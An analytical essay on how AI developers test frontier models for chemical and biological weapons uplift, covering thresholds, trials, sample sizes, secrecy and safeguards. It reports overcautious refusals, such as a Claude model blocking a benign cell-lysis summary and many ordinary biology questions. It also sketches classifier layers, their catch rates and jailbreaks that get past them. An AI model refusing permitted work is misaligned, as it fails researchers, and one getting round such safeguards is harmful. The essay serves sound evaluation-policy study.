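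Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to such accounts by saying that the outputs reflect publicly available information and don't enable real-world harm, though they accept that risks remain. The claim about public information may be true, but it doesn't address Relman's concern. He was alarmed that the chatbot chose the facts and raised the next question itself, which a search engine doesn't do. Experts on Anthropic's own panel made a similar point when they said that Mythos Preview could do weeks of reading across several fields in a single session.

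The second part is harder to assess. According to SFist, experts still think an attack would take much more than a chatbot's instructions. Relman, a microbiologist, can judge an answer about a pathogen better than most people, but he is less qualified to judge one about a transit system. His account is good evidence that that chatbot's safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that it would have helped an attacker get further.

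Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, shows how much can depend on a few experts. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they noted that this judgement relies mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Suppose that 40% of all qualified experts would give a model the top score, which is more than the third required by the rule for Mythos Preview. A panel of nine would still fail to meet the rule about 23% of the time. If three chemists were judged separately, all of them would have to give the top score, which would happen only about 6% of the time.

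The reviewers also criticised an automated test in which the model designed genetic sequences. They estimated that the human specialists in the comparison had two to ten times the model's resources, so its score may understate what it can do.

Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although METR, an outside evaluator, had tested it for other dangers. An independent check matters more when a developer relies on experts' opinions, because nobody can rerun an opinion as they can a benchmark. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly.

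### What companies keep secret

Anthropic says that some of its thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, but that it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. A full rubric lists what a good plan contains, and an attacker could use a list of critical failures to correct mistakes in a plan. Publishing the best plans and the conversations behind them would be more dangerous still. Even a detailed table of results could help an attacker choose a model for each step.

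Secrecy can also make a test less accurate. The Beam trial's rubric designers left out several key points so that the rubric would not be dangerous if it leaked. A plan could therefore have received full marks without covering any of those points, and would have got no credit for covering them well.

The other missing details contain no biology, so it is hard to see how an attacker could use them. They include the number of people in a group, their training, the highest possible score, the formula for uplift and a note that a limit has changed from 4.5 failures to 1.8. Ho and Berg give the example that OpenAI's document for o3 and o4-mini doesn't specify whether the people who did the biological red-teaming were experts. They conclude that the danger of publishing probably doesn't fully explain such gaps. Some may be oversights in documents that run to hundreds of pages.

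Anthropic is easier to criticise than its rivals because it publishes more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given a clear threshold for any individual test they had described by June 2025, so nobody could have found a mistake like the 125% figure in their tests.

### Incentives in both directions

A company has reason to play down a risk, but it can also gain from alarming findings. An alarming result makes the model look powerful, supports the case for rules that smaller rivals may struggle to meet, and gives the company a reason to reserve its best biology features for approved customers.

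The consequences of a bad result for a company also depend on which dangerous abilities it already accepts that its models have. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, so another finding at that level would require it to do little more than it already does. A finding of CB-2 would commit it to protections over a wider range of uses. The temptation to play down a result is therefore strongest at CB-2, where the evidence is also hardest for outsiders to check.

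The wording of CB-2 has changed as the models have improved. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that many models already fit this description if it was read very literally, because they made such people more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the policy to match what it had meant. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

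Since July, the policy's threshold has instead been whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model must be more capable to meet this threshold, but the new wording also covers less harmful weapons, since their consequences now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. A company that rewrites a threshold after seeing what its models can do may be correcting a badly drafted rule or avoiding an inconvenient result, and Anthropic's published evidence is compatible with either.

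## Whether test results change decisions and whether the safeguards reach an attacker

A test protects people only if it can change a decision. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its best models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. For each of these decisions, we need to ask what the company would have done with a different result.

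### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic gave Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether they were necessary. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic couldn't show to be far enough below it. Opus 4 fell under the second condition.

The best evidence that the results mattered is that Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, differently. Sonnet 4 helped people less in the planning trial, and Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the weapons threshold. In September 2025, Anthropic confirmed that only the Opus 4 family had the new classifiers.

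But Anthropic had other reasons to protect Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began to put the protections in place when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them, because it expected a later one would. It also wanted to practise running them before they became essential. A company in that position might switch them on for its best model even after a fairly reassuring score.

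Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they didn't think existing tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests showed that the danger was plausible, and no test was good enough to rule it out.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The table gives some results from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

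| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on errors in published procedures | Better than earlier models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on tacit knowledge | Above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but not above the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
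| Ten hard questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the literature | Four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |
| Seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model | Substantial help for people with laboratory experience, but also errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months |

The first result could hardly have affected the decision, because even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, beat the human average on those questions. The agent's clearest advantage was finding and combining obscure sources.

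OpenAI argued that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several increases could carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. This argument deals well with the problem that small increases can add up without triggering protections when each new model is compared only with the last. But OpenAI didn't say where the cusp was, so outsiders can't tell which scores would have kept the agent below it.

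If the agent had not outperformed o3 on any test, OpenAI might well have classified it below High, as it had o3. OpenAI said the agent's improvement had informed its decision. But the company had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year and may have been ready to use them anyway. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI later justified classifying GPT-5 as High in almost the same words.

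### An alarm that stays on

On the favourable reading of these two decisions, the tests served as a warning. Scores rose until the companies could no longer argue that their models were harmless, and both companies acted before they had proof of danger. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying its model as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

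On the less favourable reading, the tests no longer distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones. They would flag a dangerous model, but they also flagged harmless ones, so a warning didn't help anyone decide when to act.

Anthropic's later description of a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026) supports the second reading. The company's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials haven't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean letting someone build a weapon.

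Both readings can be right about different periods. The tests probably affected the decisions of 2025. The leading models now have the protections, so another high score at the same level changes nothing for them, and a low score has become very unlikely. Tests at this level still matter for developers that don't yet have such protections.

### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

For Anthropic's 2026 models, a finding of CB-1 therefore changed little, and only a finding of CB-2 could still require new action. CB-2 calls for protections over a wider range of uses, but Fable's customers might notice little difference because its classifiers already block most biology research tasks.

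Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also recommends what the whole industry should do at CB-2. Developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably get round their safeguards, and they would probably need much stronger security against theft. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, so a finding of CB-2 wouldn't oblige the company to meet the standard it thinks the danger calls for.

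The timing of the last change to CB-2 also makes the verdict harder to interpret. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and in June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new version. Under the old wording, Anthropic's description of what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards would have come close to an admission that the model met the threshold. The revision therefore seems to have determined the outcome at least as much as any test did.

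### What holds a company to its thresholds

Anthropic described earlier versions of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. It removed that language in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, which includes keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

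In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he appreciated its honesty. GovAI points out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't have similar ones. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, since they had never thought a pause was likely and preferred openness to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

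They also report Anthropic's argument that, under the old policy, a company that declared its model had crossed a higher threshold might have had to pay for very expensive protections or stop work altogether, which gave it a reason not to declare this. The new policy makes a bad result easier to admit, but it also makes the result less useful as a safeguard, because less happens when a model crosses a threshold. Any company that grades its own models faces this trade-off. An outside body that decided whether a model had crossed a threshold would reduce the problem, since it wouldn't have to pay for the protections or stop its own work. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar, with third parties deciding which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

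For now, Anthropic relies mostly on public disclosure, and has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its policy requires outside review of these reports only in narrow circumstances. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, has also been able to ask for such a review.

The law adds some pressure. Anthropic says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act begin to require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to GovAI, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code calls for a safety and security report.

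Duties like these make it harder for a company to skip testing altogether or abandon its framework quietly. But a company that writes its own framework also chooses the tests and thresholds, and it can change them openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### How the protections work

ChatGPT agent has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on work that could serve either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier checks whether each conversation involves biology. If it does, a second, slower model checks whether the answer is safe to show.

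In tests, the first classifier caught 96% of biology conversations. The second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but about 35% of what it flagged in that set was acceptable. The trained model, without either classifier, responded safely to 88% of the hardest prompts from biologists trying to break it.

As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker's request gets past the model 12% of the time and past the second classifier 16% of the time, and the two failures are independent. About 2% of requests would then succeed. OpenAI thinks an attacker would need help over weeks or months. An attacker who needed 50 useful answers would have to make about 2,500 requests, and each would give the company another chance to notice the attacker.

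In reality the layers aren't independent, because wording that gets past one may also get past the other. An attacker who found a method that worked every time would need only 50 requests. Companies call such methods universal jailbreaks and pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic says its ASL-3 classifiers are meant to stop people from extracting long chains of useful information, not to hide every fact, so one harmful answer doesn't show the design has failed. But determined users have got past protections of this kind.

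Account monitoring is supposed to catch what the filters miss. OpenAI uses automated systems and human specialists to find people who seem to be seeking a biological weapon, bans them, and may report extreme cases to the police. But a ban may not last. The operator Anthropic banned in the mosquito-borne virus case was back within days.

Vetted access is for people with a legitimate need. OpenAI planned to give approved customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on sensitive biology while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar programmes. Amodei thinks AI companies can build on the rules pharmaceutical firms have for handling dangerous materials. That would suit a large firm better than a student or an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

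### The cost to biologists

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless conversations if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 84 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless conversations, which is more than 99% of all the conversations it blocks.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) documents a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a request from Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, on biosecurity grounds. He wanted a summary of research on a way of breaking open human cells in patient samples, which helps laboratories detect infections. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Earlier versions of Opus had also refused to explain basic genetics terms, but in the same week they discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

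One question and a few anecdotes from frustrated users aren't enough to show how often Claude refuses reasonable requests. But Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions when it came out, and that an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%. The company kept the model on sale without most of those refusals, which suggests that they had added little safety. We can't tell how many remain because we don't know the original number.

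Delays to medical research do harm, even though nobody can identify the people affected. A precautionary decision may still be justified, because a pandemic could kill millions. But the delays continue as long as the protections do, so a company that adds protections because its tests are inconclusive still has a reason to look for better tests.

### Attackers who choose another model

An attacker who meets a refusal can do what Quick did and try a different model. This is the basis of a more serious objection to the whole arrangement:

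1. Companies use weapons tests to decide when to add protections.
2. The protections apply only to the models of companies that add them.
3. An attacker can download an open-weight model, which has no monitoring and can be retrained to stop refusing.
4. If that model is about as useful as the protected ones, the protections stop only people who obey the rules.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on how far open-weight models trail the best protected ones at the tasks an attacker cares about.

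Open-weight models did about as well as Opus 5 on Quick's question. Quick graded the answers himself, and the open-weight models got between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its effort level, while Opus 5 got 75%. The open-weight models cost between four cents and about a dollar, compared with just over two dollars for Opus 5. But the question concerned a harmless technique, and models that summarise papers equally well might differ greatly in how well they guide a novice through months of laboratory work. No one asked Opus 5.5 the question with its safeguards removed, so the comparison also doesn't show what the strongest model could have done.

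Better evidence is scarce because developers seldom run their most demanding tests on each other's models. Ho and Berg found that, apart from results on saturated public benchmarks, people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's test. In their June 2025 survey, they also found no published information on weapons tests from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which all release open-weight models. Meta had described some tests of Llama 4, another open-weight model, but they were less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

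That survey is well over a year old. Since then, Reflection has published biological tests of its open-weight model Beam, including the trial against Kimi K3. Tests matter most for developers like Reflection, because they can't add a classifier to a model or take it back once someone has downloaded it. A company can tighten the filters on a protected model after release, but an open-weight developer has to decide before release, with only the test results as evidence.

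The objection therefore weakens the case for one company's protections more than it weakens the case for testing. If an open-weight model is already as dangerous as a protected one, the protected model adds little risk, and its filters prevent little harm. But we would need to test both models to know whether they are equally dangerous.

### What a delay is worth

If open-weight models reached each level of ability nine months after the best protected models, the protections would keep a new ability away from most attackers for those nine months. Other defences could improve in that time.

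Whether defences improve enough depends on how long they take to build. Suppose a defence takes 18 months, work on it starts when a protected model becomes dangerous, and an equally dangerous open-weight model is released nine months later. Attackers will then have that model for nine months before the defence is ready. To close that gap, somebody would have to foresee the danger nine months before the protected model reached it. Tests could give that warning if they track progress towards a danger threshold, rather than only detecting when a model has reached it.

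Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most promising of these defences. Suppliers would check whether an order contains a worrying sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. This works the same way whether the attacker used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Hindustan Times reports that scientists and the heads of several AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. Whatever time the companies' protections have gained, Congress hasn't yet used it to pass such a law.

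Model tests can show where such defences need work. SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent included a computer-based task that involved getting round an established control on access to pathogens. The agent partly succeeded, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. Such a finding can help the people who run that control, even if attackers never use ChatGPT.

In October 2026, the British government announced another kind of defence, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government, £100 million in computing and model access from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in model credits and technical support from Anthropic. It will start by working on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab is part of a national programme worth £165 million.

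Earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against any outbreak, including a natural one, so the lab would be worth having even if every test of AI models were worthless. Tests can still help the lab set priorities, for instance by showing which kinds of attack AI models are making easier. The government seems to want both the lab and the tests. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same announcement included extra money for the AI Security Institute, which tests the models. But the lab's largest company backers are two of the developers whose models the institute tests, and most of their contribution is access to those models. It will take years to find out whether the lab can produce a vaccine or detect an outbreak sooner, and open-weight models will keep improving during that time.

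## What a credible evaluation would have to show

Many disputes about weapons tests arise because the testers did not specify details such as who the attacker was, what the comparison group could use, or what would change after a bad result. A credible evaluation would settle these points before anyone saw a result. Other fields have worked out much of the method. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts 33 guidelines from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

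*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes one of the most thorough attempts so far at a credible evaluation. In the trial, 527 people planned an attack on behalf of a fictional attacker, some with an unreleased AI model and others with only a search engine. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. 137 people planned chemical attacks and 139 planned biological ones, so there has been one controlled trial of planning for chemical attacks.

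### A named attacker

If testers don't specify what kind of attacker they have in mind, readers will imagine their own, and the same result will reassure one person and alarm another. For chemical and biological plans, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in the subject but not to have completed a degree in it. Participants also received a fixed budget and a page about the attacker's life and motives. More than 2,000 people registered, and the team checked each one's background by hand.

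The team was precise enough to make the limits of its result clear. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold explicitly covers people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so a reassuring result from people who haven't finished a degree in the subject can't show that a model falls short of CB-1.

Testers also have to specify what the attacker lacks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, a lack of skill still limits people acting alone, while organised groups can pool their skills. Insiders have already passed the checks that would stop a stranger. Even a small gain from a model could matter a great deal to a state that can combine it with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

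The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. Suppose a model doesn't help complete novices but raises the success rate of people with some training by 20 percentage points. A trial with equal numbers of each would show an average gain of 10 points, which is wrong for both groups.

### A baseline the attacker would really use

The comparison group should have whatever the attacker would have without the model. Otherwise, the measured effect may include help that was available anyway, or the model may look harmless because it was compared with something equally dangerous.

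For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance in biology and other fields. The comparison groups in those trials had used anything from basic internet search to human experts. Paskov and colleagues recommend separating a trial's comparison group from the fixed reference point used to compare results across years. A trial could then give its comparison group today's search engines and still report how much novices have improved since 2021.

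Small restrictions can change which kind of attacker the baseline represents. Active Site, for example, banned posting questions, so its baseline represents only an attacker too afraid of discovery to ask strangers for help.

The practitioners also suggested ways to stop the comparison group from using AI, including locked-down laptops and separate schedules for the two groups. They proposed letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty, so that the researchers could leave those people out of a second analysis.

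Testers should also publish both groups' success rates, not just the ratio between them. If 60% of novices succeeded with a model and 58% succeeded without it, the uplift would be tiny but the danger would be enormous. Reducing that danger would require controls on materials and laboratories, since protections on the model would barely affect it.

### The hardest steps

A model can have a dangerous ability despite a low average score on a benchmark. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, imagine a model that answers only 25% of the questions correctly, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task in making a weapon.

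Their framework therefore starts with the attack and works down to the questions. It divides an attack into broad categories of activity, each category into elements, and each element into tasks. For each task, it lists the questions an attacker would need to ask and turns them into prompts for the model. Testers can add up the results at any level to see which part of an attack a model helps with most. The framework also includes work that isn't biological, such as keeping the plan secret, and the decision to attempt an attack at all, since a helpful model might give someone the confidence to try. So far, the only biological agents it covers are bacteria.

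In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (2025), Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues tried 1,010 of these prompts on an openly available model that they don't name. They chose prompts that ordinary search tools couldn't answer, so the benchmark comes closer to measuring uplift than a test of textbook knowledge does. Fifteen experts rated 942 of the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each one.

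That last rating addresses a gap, because advice that a novice ignores gives no uplift. But it is an expert's guess about novices, and experts' guesses about the Active Site trial were far too high. A better check would be to give some of the answers to novices and see what they do with them. The ratings also take much longer than automatic marking, since each expert had 200 to 400 answers to read.

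*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, similarly recommends matching tasks to the steps on a path to harm, so that testers can use the scores to estimate whether a model could manage the whole path. This matters because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift so far as large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for a complete operation. A test that covers only information would therefore measure the stage where uplift is largest, which may also be the stage that hinders attackers least.

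Human trials have the same problem. Gupta's participants planned every stage from acquiring materials to deployment, but didn't carry any out. One practitioner told Paskov and her co-authors that researchers have to restrict the possible paths to study anything, so a trial that finds no uplift on one path can't rule it out on the others. A company that relies on such a trial should say which paths the trial left out and why they are less worrying.

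### People who can use the model well

A trial can miss a model's dangerous ability if participants don't know how to use it. Practitioners suggested remedies including screening people for experience with AI, dividing experienced users evenly between the groups, and training everyone. Gupta and colleagues balanced their groups by experience. Hong and colleagues gave a lesson before the Active Site trial, but participants still used anywhere from almost no tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to 1.4 million.

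How much training is enough depends on what the company wants to know. One practitioner interviewed complained that people confuse two questions: how well people can use a model now, and how well they will use it a few years after its release. Answering the first may be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers, but an open-weight developer has to answer the second before release. To do that, the developer would need at least one group of very practised users, perhaps with better tools than the public has.

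The model also has to stay the same throughout the trial, or at least change for everyone at once. One research team noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed. Participants in the Active Site trial received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in the last few weeks of the study. This kept the trial current, but the result can't be attributed to any single model. Developers could avoid the problem by promising researchers access to a fixed version.

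### Enough participants

Suppose that 6% of novices can finish a laboratory project with the internet alone, and that researchers want to detect a model that doubles this to 12%. They use the usual two-sided 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

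Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction measures how much chance affects the results, and the bottom is the square of the difference that the researchers hope to see. With 6% and 12%, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 = 353

A trial needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, to reliably detect the difference between rates of 6% and 12%. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total. In a group of 77, that difference is about five people, which could easily arise by chance.

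Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At those rates, the formula requires fewer than 70 people per group. The trial was too small because the work was much harder for novices than they had expected.

Intermediate milestones usually need fewer people because more participants reach them. A doubling then changes the outcome for a larger share of the group.

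| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
| 50% | 56% | about 1,080 |

As the last row shows, measuring a milestone reduces the number of participants needed only if the model has a large effect on whether people reach it. A gain of six percentage points is harder to detect from a baseline of 50% than from 6%, because results vary more by chance when the success rate is near 50%. People who reach a milestone may also never finish the project. Researchers should therefore choose milestones that people almost always reach if they go on to finish and often miss if they don't.

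A longer trial can also reduce the number of people needed. If extra months raised the two success rates from 6% and 12% to 20% and 40%, about 80 people per group would be enough. Hong and colleagues recommend longer trials or larger pilots for much the same reason.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, think the usual rules about sample size matter less when the aim is to describe how people use a model. But they accept that a larger study is still better, because it will show more of the ways people and models interact.

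### Thresholds and actions fixed beforehand

A company can explain away any result if nobody has decided what a bad one would look like. Gupta and colleagues published a strict rule that counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The uplift also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to improve a plan they had already written. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones came from people with access to the model.

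The model didn't exceed the limits for chemical or biological weapons, but it did for radiological ones. Amazon changed the model's training and filters and ran the test again, and the model stayed within the limits. This is Amazon's own account, but it describes a test that found a problem and led to a change, which critics who call the tests theatre say doesn't happen.

The rule makes a false alarm unlikely but could miss real uplift. A model that greatly improved existing plans but did nothing for people starting from scratch would pass. In chemistry, the tested model helped people improve the operational side of an existing plan, but this didn't count as material uplift.

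The correction for testing many outcomes also makes uplift harder to find. The biological comparison had 49 people with the model from the start and 90 without it. If plans were scored out of 10, with a standard deviation of two points, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain without the correction. With a correction for 20 outcomes, the gain would have to be about 1.4 points for the same chance. The trial could therefore easily have missed a one-point gain, the smallest that counts as material under its own rule.

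A better rule would set two limits for uplift. The company would add protections if uplift was above the upper limit, could relax them if it was below the lower one, and would keep them and gather more evidence if it was in between. A trial would count as reassuring only if it was large enough to rule out uplift above the lower limit.

People who will act on the result should also write down beforehand what they expect and what each outcome would mean to them. Experts recorded their forecasts before the Active Site trial, which showed that the result surprised people. Without those forecasts, anyone could have called it obvious. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and her co-authors suggested also asking decision-makers in advance whether the tasks fairly represent the real work. Those who agreed that they do would find it harder to dismiss the test as unrealistic later.

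### Access for outsiders

One practitioner told Paskov and her co-authors that readers of the safety documents for new models often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies that the interviews covered were unlikely ever to be published, because of security or commercial confidentiality.

McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies misusing their control over the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done anything similar when testing its models for weapons risks, but outsiders could hardly tell if one had. That is a good reason to adopt the confidential independent review that McCaslin and colleagues propose. Before starting work with a developer, researchers can also negotiate the right to publish,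 though a small team may lack the bargaining power to get it.

### A route from the score to real danger

In the Amazon trial, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemistry cases and 19% of the biology cases they assessed, but the trial found no material uplift in either subject. A developer that had measured only the quality of the model's teaching would have raised an alarm about both. To interpret any score, we need an argument that connects it to what an attacker could do.

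Gupta and colleagues provide one such argument. They had experts estimate each plan's chance of leading to a successful attack, then compared those estimates with how often known attempts had succeeded. This relates the estimates to events outside the test. But experts tend to overestimate novices, and few attempts are known, especially in biology.

SecureBio proposes a cheaper method that it calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research. Once trials have shown that people with a certain level of antibodies rarely fall ill, researchers can measure antibodies in people given a new vaccine instead of waiting to see who gets sick. SecureBio hopes that benchmark scores could stand in for laboratory trials in the same way.

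To find these correlates, researchers would record everything participants asked a model during a trial and identify where its advice determined whether they succeeded. They would then find or write benchmark tasks that test for the same advice. If the next model did much better on those tasks, they would expect it to help novices more. The reanalysis of the DNA task in the Active Site trial was a start, since it identified one kind of bad advice and checked whether newer models still gave it.

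But one trial gives only one point on the graph. If researchers measured both the benchmark score and the uplift for five models, the correlation between the two would have to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With one new model tested every six months, collecting those five points would take two years. The benchmark could also stop predicting uplift if developers trained their models on tasks like those in it, because scores might then rise without novices getting any more help.

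### Two trials a year

Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, agrees with Ho and Berg that laboratory trials should take place about every six months. In a post for METR, he proposes that companies keep using benchmarks on each new model between trials, since they often have only days or weeks to test a model before releasing it. The trials would show whether the benchmarks were still valid.

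These tests cost less than many people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to run again, but he points out that it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which now often happens within months.

But these figures are for a trial with 153 people. At the same cost per person, a trial with 700 would cost nearly $9 million. The real figure might be lower because most of the costs are fixed, according to Righetti. He suggests that AI companies could pool their money or government institutes could run the trials.

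Righetti considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, so one team couldn't run two such trials a year on its own. He expects later trials to be quicker because researchers now know how to run them. Shared tasks would also help. Some of the practitioners Paskov and her co-authors interviewed want several organisations to build a common library of tasks.

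Trials with experts would be harder still. Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical thresholds both concern what experts could do with a model, but expert teams are difficult to recruit and expensive to keep. Researchers can check whether a novice has followed a known procedure, but it is much less clear how to score original research. The trials would also need stricter oversight, because a skilled team that succeeded might produce something dangerous. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

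Recruiting enough participants may be the hardest problem. If the attacker is a team of four, a trial with 350 teams in each of two groups would need 2,800 scientists. Researchers would have to get more data from each person, for example by having the same experts work on some problems with a model and on similar problems without one. They could also measure how long a task takes instead of whether anyone completes it, since a smaller trial can often detect a difference in time. A trial that measures time could show that a model saves experts months, but not that it lets them do something they couldn't do without it.

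### Old results, unsafe tests and the cost of waiting

The most common objection to such trials is that they are out of date by the time they end. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. This is a bigger problem for a finding of no uplift, which may not hold for the next model released. A finding that a model gives dangerous help is still useful, because a more capable successor probably does too.

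Some of a trial's results stay useful for longer. The success rate of the internet-only group doesn't depend on any model, and experts disagreed widely about what it would be before the Active Site trial. Researchers can use it to plan how many people later trials need. The record of which advice helped or failed also remains useful if researchers can link it to a benchmark.

Six months of uncertainty may be tolerable for models that a company can still control. Righetti accepts that his schedule doesn't work for irreversible releases, or when the danger in the meantime would be too great. An open-weight developer would need to wait for a trial or show that its model is no better than one already tested in a trial.

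Another objection is that only an actual attempt to make a weapon would be a fully realistic test. Gupta and colleagues accept this limit as permanent. Evaluators usually substitute something harmless that requires similar skills, as Active Site did. How similar it is remains a matter of judgement, and Ackerman and colleagues admit that nobody who designs these tests has carried out a biological attack.

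Researchers could also split the stages among different participants, so that nobody completes a dangerous sequence. But this makes it hard to estimate the chance that one person would pass every stage. If 20% of one group pass one stage and 10% of a different group pass another, the share of people who would pass both could be anything from zero to 10%. The same people should therefore attempt as many of the harmless stages as possible. Experts would then have to estimate success only for the dangerous ones.

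The strongest objection is that demanding this much evidence could be reckless, because missing a danger is so much worse than adding an unnecessary filter. SecureBio argues that people who insist on better evidence rarely account for the risk of waiting for it. This objection would be decisive if a company had to meet all these requirements before it added safeguards to a model.

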